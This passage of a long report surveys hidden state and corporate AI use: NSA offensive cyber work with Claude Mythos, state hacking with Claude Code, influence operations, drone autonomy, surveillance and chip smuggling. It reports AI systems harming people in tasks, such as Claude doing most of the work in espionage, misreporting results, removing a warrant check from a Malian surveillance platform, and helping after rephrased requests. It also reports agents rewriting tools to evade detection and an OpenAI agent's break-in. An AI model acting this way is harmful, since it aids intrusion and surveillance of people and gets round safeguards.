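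The program stayed hidden for about three and a half years, counting from early 2022, and exposure did not end it. The unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to identify Palestinians by their faces. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* attributes the story to leaked documents and military sources. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* calls the documents "alleged."

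### Britain's exemptions

No comparable leak has shown how Britain's agencies use AI. Privacy International, a London campaign group, tried to work this out from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, including boasts by agency chiefs. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to sort vast amounts of public and private data. The group thinks the tools can likely gauge people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets.

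Privacy International's hedges matter because it found much better evidence of spending than of use. The UK government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years in 2025, and the Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for the agencies. Any agency that stores a lot of data would need such investment and hosting. Privacy International also campaigns and litigates against these agencies.

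Its complaint about the law is easier to check, since the statutes are public:

- Data protection. Intelligence services follow [Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018], a regime separate from the one for companies and other public bodies, as ICO's *Guide to Intelligence Services Processing* explains. A minister can also sign a certificate that exempts data from many of its rules on national security grounds.
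- Freedom of information. The law gives the public no right to request documents from the agencies, and other public bodies can refuse to release information about them.
- Large datasets. Since 2024, agencies have needed lighter approval to keep datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and a judge can approve a whole category at once. The agencies had lobbied for looser rules on data for AI, according to a Guardian report that Verdict summarized.

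Privacy International (2025) had already told a parliamentary committee that the government had missed chances for nearly a decade to create legal bases for its AI tools. Britain's exemptions, like the EU AI Act's military exemption, deny outsiders records that might reveal a breach.

### What the NSA says it wants

NSA officials have said more about the AI they want than about the AI they use. On August 27, 2026, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it was seeking "access to all the models" from leading developers. He did not name the companies, identify the models the NSA already used or confirm that anyone had given it an unreleased one (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). In September the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI could speed up data work that takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*).

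Neither official said whose data the models would process. An agency that tracked only foreign spies would want the same tools as one that scored whole populations, so the remarks do little to distinguish the two possibilities.

Kosiba also promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, but this safeguard comes at the last of the five steps. If software has already read everyone's messages by then, an analyst's careful review of the top 100 files does not protect the privacy of everyone else.

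### Models that find software flaws

To break into a foreign ministry's network, an agency needs a way past the ministry's defenses, often a mistake in the software. The most valuable mistakes are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Someone has to find the mistake and then write an exploit, a program that uses it to get in. A model that can do both gives an agency more ways in and lets it replace those that its targets close.

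Finding software flaws also serves defense, because an agency that finds a flaw in its own software can have it fixed. This makes the NSA's early access to Claude Mythos Preview hard to interpret. Axios had two sources for its *Scoop* (2026) but could not establish how the agency was using the model. Anthropic had restricted the model to around 40 organizations, only 12 of which were named. Other organizations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses.

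In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The model could help break into networks in China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives the stated rationale that America's adversaries will use such tools too.

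The Financial Times account is plausible, and Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations. But the account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the targets nor the results are public. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that governments guard such programs unusually closely because exposing an operation against a foreign target can have serious diplomatic consequences. He also said contractors with security clearances have always worked beside the operators.

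It is also unclear what agencies do with the software flaws a model finds. Under a process that the White House made public in 2017, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how many flaws that was or how long it had used them first. Officials who review flaws one at a time could struggle to keep up if a model found thousands.

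Spying by hacking usually breaks the law of the target's country, while the spy's own country authorizes it. No treaty bans it in general. The *Global Call* proposes a limit on large-scale cyberattacks, but an agency quietly reading a ministry's email would probably not cross it.

### The encryption secret

The NSA has also been discussing code-breaking with AI companies in secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government since the summer of 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

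On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In August, Kosiba had mentioned only a voluntary testing program. VandeHei names no sources for the claim about rejected models, so it remains an allegation. The companies' announcement supports much of the encryption story.

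Asking for a pause is not a prohibited use, and it may well have been prudent. The episode is still useful evidence of how well such secrets hold, because competing companies and a spy agency kept this one for months, and it came out as officials and companies decided to warn the public. The NSA reads foreign messages, so it would also have an obvious interest in using the mathematics itself, but that is an inference from motive, and nobody has reported that it is doing so.

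### Warrants, closed oversight and one test

Agencies answer that their secret work is still subject to oversight. In Britain a minister signs each warrant for bulk interception, a senior judge must approve it, and inspectors check how the agencies use it. A special tribunal hears complaints, partly in private.

They also argue that bulk data saves lives, and they have some evidence. David Anderson, a senior British lawyer, examined about 60 case studies in 2016 and accepted the agencies' case for most of their bulk powers. Israeli officers made the same claim about the archive on Azure. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions have complicated an American case against a man accused of joining the October 7 attacks, and that six recordings are evidence in the case. But the value varies from program to program. In 2014 a US government oversight board found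 no instance involving a threat to the country in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

For more than a decade, British intelligence agencies secretly collected phone and internet records in bulk and compiled datasets mostly about people not suspected of wrongdoing. The government acknowledged both practices only in 2015, after the Snowden disclosures increased pressure for openness. Privacy International sued and obtained confidential files. Its legal officer told The Intercept (2016) that the data could include medical records, financial information and petitions people had signed.

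In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that both practices had violated the right to privacy until the government acknowledged them, because supervision and public rules had been inadequate. Two years later MI5, the domestic security service, admitted that it had unlawfully spied on Privacy International itself, according to The Canary.

The tribunal found the fault only after the practices had become public, and inspections behind closed doors had not stopped it. It also accepted that the practices complied with human rights law once the government had acknowledged them and improved supervision, so the collection could continue. Such a case is hard to bring against an AI program that no government has acknowledged.

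AI may also make the inspectors' job harder. Brian Leveson, who led the British inspections as Investigatory Powers Commissioner, warned that AI could widen the scope of surveillance, according to a summary of Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. Inspectors can read a warrant and ask whether the analyst had good grounds for it, but to judge software that has scored millions of people, they would also need to test how often it is wrong.

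## States under sanctions or embargo

No independent court or inspector checks the spy agencies of Russia, Iran, North Korea or China, so outsiders learn about their AI programs mostly from American companies and rival governments. The best-documented prohibited use in these countries is hacking with American commercial models, which breaks the companies' terms and the laws of the victims' countries. Ukrainian investigators have found captured Russian drones with computers that can recognize targets, but it is less clear whether those drones attack without an operator's approval. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of running biological weapons programs but has published nothing that links either program to AI.

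### What exposure can still cost

A heavily sanctioned government has little trade left to lose, but it can still lose the people and companies that help it get around the sanctions if its AI program is exposed.

| | Main restrictions | What exposure can still cost |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Western trade sanctions, much tighter since 2022 | Middlemen who resell Western parts |
| Iran | US sanctions, and UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 | Accounts with foreign AI companies, and the credibility of outlets that pose as independent |
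| North Korea | UN sanctions since 2006 | Front companies, and wages from remote jobs that its workers get under false names |
| China's military | US and EU arms embargoes since 1989, and US export controls on advanced chips | Chips and foreign partners for the civilian companies that supply it |

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic on accounts it had banned, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for German-made magnetic sensors that a Chinese distributor could supply. In emails to suppliers, the manager hid who would receive the goods and claimed that the customer wanted the sensors for biomedical work. But the manager's briefings to the bureau's director, which Claude also helped write, described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Publishing the distributor's name would probably close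 that route, regardless of Russia's existing reputation.

All four governments also value deniability. If an army admits to a hacking campaign, the victims can justify retaliation more easily. A propaganda article loses most of its force once readers know a foreign ministry paid for it.

### Hacking with American models

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, but people there reach them through resellers, foreign phone numbers and stolen account keys. A hacker who uses Claude sends every request to servers where Anthropic can look for misuse, but when a model runs on a classified American network, its supplier sees almost nothing.

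In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

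Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, about 3 to 4 percent of the total time. The estimated human share of the whole campaign is higher, presumably because people also planned it.

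These percentages measure labor, but a few minutes spent choosing a government agency as a target matter more than hours of scanning its network. Claude was also unreliable. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's November report left out the technical identifiers that would have let other companies look for the same intruders, so outsiders had to take much of the account on trust.

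By September 2026 Anthropic had a more detailed Russian case, in which it linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that American and British officials attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. When security software began to detect their tools, AI agents rewrote the tools until it no longer detected them.

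Microsoft had published its own report in July on one of the campaign's methods, an attack on hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. The report is a partial check on Anthropic's account because the two companies see different evidence.

It is hard to tell which hackers work for a government. Another group that Anthropic banned ran an espionage operation against roughly fifty organizations, and its AI agents collected foreign military documents while the operators were away. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. Their AI agents looked for weaknesses in foreign governments' networks, but the operators kept their hands-on attacks to victims inside China. They could have been state contractors, students building a reputation, or both. Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because one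 person with AI can now run a campaign that used to need a skilled team.

Google's security researchers, who also investigate break-ins at other companies, report a similar trend. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers became more productive in late 2025 when they used AI to research victims, deceive them and write malware. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in May, described hackers using AI on an industrial scale.

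The Chinese campaign targeted about 30 organizations but got into only a handful. It resembles the large-scale cyberattacks that the *Global Call* would ban more than one agency quietly reading a ministry's email does. But both the campaign and the email reading are espionage, and neither destroys anything.

### Invented workers and invented newsrooms

North Korea uses AI to earn money. Its citizens apply for remote programming jobs under false names and send most of the pay home. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that these workers brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to prepare what may have been fraudulent job applications. OpenAI could not establish where the users were, but their behavior matched what investigators had publicly attributed to North Korea. It thought some users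 might be contractors, including people in the United States who looked after the equipment.

The fraud works only if it stays hidden, because an employer who learned who was on the payroll would have to stop paying them. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, so it is a much clearer breach than most of the propaganda the same companies report.

Russian state media used Claude as an extra editor. Anthropic banned four accounts that had prepared material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, and confirmed that some of the text went on air. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The one Telegram post that exactly matched this user's output had about 2,000 views. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a second Russian operation, a content farm with links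 to Rybar, a pro-war network.

Iranian propaganda offices used Claude to plan whole campaigns, including one that attributed false claims to American think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. An official at the agency that runs Iran's cultural attachés wrote that their role was "not to be the narrator, but the director." These users hid their location with foreign phone numbers and private networks, but they told Claude which institutions they worked for, and some of their documents carried official branding.

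Operators probably based in China made a similar mistake. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced the removal of two groups of their accounts. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one operation posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. Its staff also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which discussed how to avoid detection.

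Most of these operations broke the companies' terms, but they may not have broken any law on AI. The EU's ban on manipulation, for example, applies only where there is significant harm, which a post with 2,000 views would rarely cause.

### What captured drones show

Russia advertises some of its drones, but a captured one lets investigators see what is inside. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could use AI to find and select targets. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer, of a type that robot makers use for image recognition, on a Chinese circuit board. It had only one satellite navigation receiver. The agency concluded that the drone could navigate by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground, which would help it fly through jamming.

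The computer shows that the V2U could run recognition software on board, but not whether the software or an operator chooses the target. Many drones on both sides keep following an object after an operator has marked it, even when the radio link fails in the last few hundred meters. Under the Pentagon's definitions these are semi-autonomous weapons, and they can use much the same hardware as drones that select their own targets. To tell the two types apart, investigators would need to recover the software and work out how the crew had set it.

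A second claim, also from June 2025, is weaker. Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian general, said that a downed version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia now builds itself, had a thermal camera and a similar Nvidia computer, and could find and strike targets without outside commands. Ukrainian examiners later found cameras and radio modems on drones of the same family, which let Russian operators steer them in flight. The modems would be unnecessary weight if those drones needed no operator, though designers might want both options.

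The clearest evidence that anyone in Russia wants to remove the human operator from attack drones is a software project. In May 2026 a small team began using Claude to write code for a swarm of exploding drones. According to Anthropic, a language model on each drone was to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The drones could select targets, including a category called "person," and detonate without human approval. The team trained its recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly," and used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstrations.

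The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flights. Anthropic considers the team freelancers rather than a Russian state body, and could not verify their claim that the defense ministry had helped pay for the work. The project shows that a few engineers can attempt such a weapon and that at least one Russian group has tried, but it isn't evidence of army policy.

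North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI, but no outsider appears to have taken one apart. No treaty governs autonomous weapons, so if Russian drones were already choosing human targets, the Russian government would stay silent mainly to keep Ukraine from adapting and to protect its supply of Nvidia computers.

### Surveillance at home and abroad

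Chinese police and security offices use AI for routine paperwork about people they consider a threat. Anthropic banned a group of accounts whose users appeared to have links to a city's cyber police, a police academy and a local state security bureau. The bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the method into a manual for its staff. It also asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In another session, Claude refused to help with a weekly report on potential troublemakers, but produced guidance on controlling ten named private citizens after the user rephrased the request.

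Other users compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. A separate operation looked for informants among Uyghurs in Syria and picked out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that a contractor for Chinese state security ran this operation.

Anthropic is more certain about Iran. It banned 16 accounts that belonged to two units with ties to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That unit used Claude to analyze 155,216 posts on Twitter and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Both units sent their findings to a shared system that kept a file on each person, with a tab labeled "action" and entries for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

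Watching 39 accounts is targeted surveillance, but a third Iranian user worked on a system closer to mass surveillance. It combined license plate cameras with equipment that picks up the identifiers of passing phones, a setup that records everyone who goes by. UNESCO's recommendation against mass surveillance is not binding, so the firmest prohibition on most of these projects was Anthropic's usage policy.

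Claude usually refused when the Iranian units asked it outright to profile people or write propaganda, but it often helped them build profiling software, which a programmer can describe as an ordinary database.

China also sells surveillance equipment openly. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 63 countries where Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology, compared with 32 for American companies. No general ban prohibits selling camera systems, and a buyer may use one to direct traffic. Foreign customers are more likely than the Chinese sellers to have a reason for secrecy.

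A government that buys from neither can use an American model for similar work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service that covers all three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of this data, but at the consultant's request Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes files on individuals. The platform runs on models hosted in Mali, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

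### The Chinese army's paperwork

An army under embargo may still publish much of what it buys. China's military, the People's Liberation Army, publishes many of its purchases so that suppliers will compete. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined about 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state defense companies had published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment and identified 273 suppliers. Only 8 percent of those suppliers were on American sanctions or export control lists.

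The same kind of record shows the PLA adopting freely downloadable models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote to the US commerce secretary about this, relying largely on a study of procurement records by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Military hospitals and units that plan for wartime mobilization had reportedly begun using DeepSeek. Other documents pointed to tests in command and intelligence work, and police forces were building it into surveillance systems.

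Moolenaar is a critic of China who was calling for tighter limits on chip sales, and he got most of this information second-hand. One article he cited, from another Washington think tank, described in its title the army's use of DeepSeek as "non-combat duties". A chatbot in a military hospital is no closer to a red line than one in a civilian hospital. The tests in command systems matter more, but it is seldom clear from a purchasing notice whether the software drafts summaries or recommends targets.

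These notices can still do harm. American rules on Nvidia's advanced H200 chip require exporters to certify that no military user will get it. Moolenaar used the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek to argue that nobody can honestly certify this for any Chinese customer. A hospital's software contract was thus used to argue for cutting off a whole industry. How DeepSeek obtained its own chips is a separate dispute.

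The PLA presumably buys its most sensitive systems without public notices, but outsiders have learned of some military work. A user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defenses. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability. The user later changed the standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. No treaty forbids planning software, and American forces have comparable tools. A planner would have good reason to hide the target list, so it is surprising that an American company had a copy.

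Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, so some users did not know that an American company could see their work. Anthropic saw a user with likely PLA ties analyze footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. It also saw working passwords for a Russian government database, sent by an IT worker who handled data for an agency associated with the defense ministry. Both users had chosen a Chinese model, perhaps partly to keep their data away from American companies.

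### Biological and chemical weapons

The U.S. State Department (2025) publishes a yearly assessment of whether other countries obey arms control agreements. The April 2025 edition covers 2024 and discusses the biological activities of all four countries.

| | Finding on biological weapons | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program and violates the Biological Weapons Convention | None |
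| North Korea | Has a national offensive program and violates the convention | None |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | None |
| China | Military research on toxins raises concerns, and its destruction of an older program is unproven | "Probably is capable" of using public AI tools |

The department's case against Russia rests partly on behavior that outsiders can see. Russia inherited the Soviet germ-weapons program, and it has made disclosing information about that program a crime. Each year it tells other members of the convention that it has nothing new to declare about its defensive research, and it has never declared its military biological sites. It is also renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. A renovated laboratory could also serve defensive research, which the convention allows, so the finding that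 the program is offensive must depend on intelligence that the department has not published.

North Korea last filed a declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1990, when it reported nothing relevant. The US State Department thinks North Korea can make bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use. It also thinks the country can engineer organisms with gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, an ability that North Korea's academy of sciences has reported.

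The department's sentence about China describes what Chinese researchers could do with tools that anyone can use. The Washington Times (2025) misreported it as saying that China's military "is using artificial intelligence" in this work.

The U.S. State Department has also accused states of violating chemical weapons commitments, though none of these accusations depends on AI. In 2022 it found that Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar had failed to meet their obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). In May 2024 it accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers, and it sanctioned three Russian government bodies and four companies over chemical and biological weapons. North Korea never joined the convention, so keeping a stockpile does not violate it.

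The only public hint of a connection between AI and a state program comes from Anthropic, which did not name the countries involved. In May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain, better at spreading and at evading immunity. Civilians appeared to be leading the work, but they planned to do it at a military research institute. They had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its operator returned within days and soon began sending biology questions to more permissive models. In another case, a researcher on a national program to redesign toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

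Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity by institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Work on making a virus more dangerous can help vaccine designers. The Biological Weapons Convention judges such work by its purpose, and a grant application is a poor guide to purpose. Most scientists in the Soviet program themselves believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

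The accused governments reject the findings. After an earlier edition of the American assessment in April 2021, Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said it lacked any conclusive evidence and belonged in "the category of information noise," according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia has in turn accused the United States of running a military biological program in Ukraine, but it failed to persuade the UN Security Council to investigate in 2022. Iran has told other members of the biological convention that it has no biodefense program and has done only "some defensive studies." China says it complies with the chemical treaty. It declared a small past program in 1997, and international inspectors had visited more than 500 times by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status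 at a Glance*.

### Who collects the evidence

Almost everything known about these programs comes from parties with a stake in them. Ukraine wants its allies to tighten sanctions, and evidence of American computers in Russian drones helps its case. But Ukraine publishes photographs and part numbers that other investigators can compare with manufacturers' records, while the State Department provides much less that anyone can check.

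Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it accuses. WDBO (2026), a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic published its September report while preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced a resignation over safety. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called the misuse "allegedly malicious." But the report also embarrasses friends of the United States. It attributes a propaganda campaign to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence, and a surveillance product for the Persian Gulf to a company that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean.

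A larger distortion is that the companies catch only people who use models on American servers, and they catch the careless ones most easily. A Russian agency that downloads a Chinese model and runs it in its own building won't appear in any threat report. Several users Anthropic banned already had models of their own, including the one who planned attacks on air defenses. So the reports probably contain too many contractors, students and provincial offices and too few of the best-funded programs.

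These misuse reports also cover only one side's hackers. Anthropic's contracts with American agencies have allowed offensive cyber operations, so it had no reason to list those among its cases of misuse. Chinese authorities publish their own accusations. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had hacked the center that keeps the country's official time. China and Russia both deny sponsoring hackers.

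A more neutral body used to investigate North Korea, one of the four. This UN panel of experts, which had members from Russia and China as well as the United States, monitored the sanctions and produced the estimate of what North Korea's remote workers earn. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. The United States and ten partners then set up a replacement, which neither Russia nor China has joined.

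## Firms that fear regulators or export controls

A government can hide a whole program, but a company usually has to show some of its work to win customers, investors and staff. It tries to hide whatever could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier. The biggest well-documented secret of this kind is the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China, which breaks American trade rules but isn't a prohibited use of AI. Few known firms sell a product that uses AI in a banned way. The clearest example is a face-recognition company that several European regulators have fined.

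In March 2024 a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a message seeking partners to help move Nvidia processors to buyers in China. Within half an hour his business partner allegedly told him to delete every mention of China because it would draw the US government's attention. Prosecutors used the exchange in a smuggling case two years later, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

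Under the inequality set out earlier, a firm may do best to announce its model and hide the chips that trained it, much as a sanctioned state may show off a drone and conceal its suppliers. But a famous model makes people ask what hardware it needed, which raises the chance that outsiders discover the chips.

| Firm | What it wants people to see | What it hid, allegedly hid or disclosed late | From whom |
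|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its models and research papers | Banned American chips (alleged) | US officials, perhaps also Beijing |
| Chip brokers | Their stock, when they sell inside China | The real buyers | US officials and chipmakers |
| Clearview AI | Its results, when it sells to police | Its existence, then its customers | The people in its database |
| NSO Group | Its work against terrorists and criminals | Its customers and their targets | The targets, and the makers of the software it attacks |
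| OpenAI | Its models' abilities | A break-in by one of its agents | The Australian government |

### DeepSeek's models and its chips

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models the People's Liberation Army has adopted, publishes more about its work than most of its American rivals do. Its December 2024 report on an earlier model, V3, lists the training hardware as 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the American export limits of the time. In late April 2026 the company released V4, which anyone may download and reuse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, even gives the mathematical function that helps decide which specialist parts of the network process each piece of text.

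Two months before that release, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American rules barred from shipment to China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the US government expected the company to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of them.

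The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters did not publish the official's name or the number of chips. An earlier account, which Bloomberg summarized in *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), also relied on unnamed sources. The two reports agree, but they could share sources.

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia declined to comment in February, but it had told Tom's Hardware in response to the December report that it had seen no substantiation of the alleged scheme. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it pursued every tip. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not say whether DeepSeek had the chips.

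The prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs makes the allegation hard to test. If an outside expert examined V4 and found no trace of Blackwells, the official could reply that the government had expected this. Testing it would require other evidence, such as shipping records, photographs of the site or an employee's testimony.

The evidence about V4 since its release is mixed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, concludes that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips but describes the company as limited to Hoppers, the generation before Blackwell. It contrasts DeepSeek with Chinese laboratories that relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia hardware abroad. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run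 on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek itself said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many customers V4's larger version could serve. A company with a large stock of Blackwells might not have that shortage, unless it was saving them for training.

V4 uses a compact four-bit number format in the later stages of its training, which fits the official's account slightly better because Blackwells handle such formats directly and Hoppers don't. But Huawei's next chip also supports them, and DeepSeek said it was waiting for that chip to arrive in volume, so it may have been preparing for it.

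DeepSeek may have to worry about Chinese officials as well as American ones. Chinese officials want domestic chips to succeed, and ChinaTalk describes DeepSeek as carrying more of that expectation than any other laboratory. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (Cheng, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, presented V4 as a symbolic break from Nvidia. If DeepSeek admitted that it had made the model with smuggled American chips, it would undermine that account, even if American officials never heard the admission.

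*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials from several American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which names organizations that American firms can't supply without a license. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel's approval doesn't confirm the allegation that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, because agencies can list a company for other reasons, including military ties. The public evidence for the allegation is thin, but it is plausible because so many restricted chips have reached China.

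### How many chips reach China

The narrowest counts come from public records. For its September report, *Covert Compute*, the Washington nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government purchasing documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

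Together these come to about $15 million, which is tiny compared with the chip industry's sales. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and its purchasing records cover little more than six months, so its totals are minimums. They are useful because others can check them. The records show that some buyers did not bother to leave the chips out of their own paperwork, perhaps because the rule they were breaking was a foreign one.

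American prosecutors have described much larger flows:

- The $160 million case. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty.

- The $2.5 billion case. In March 2026 the department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

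The headline sums are larger than the amounts prosecutors have traced to China. In the first case, the plea deal indicates that about 1,776 chips reached China, which would be worth roughly $50 million. In the second, the indictment specifies $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the total, though it also alleges that most of the servers went to China.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, published the best current estimate of this smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

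Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, then raised it on the assumption that journalists and investigators notice only about a quarter of the smuggling. The result was about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

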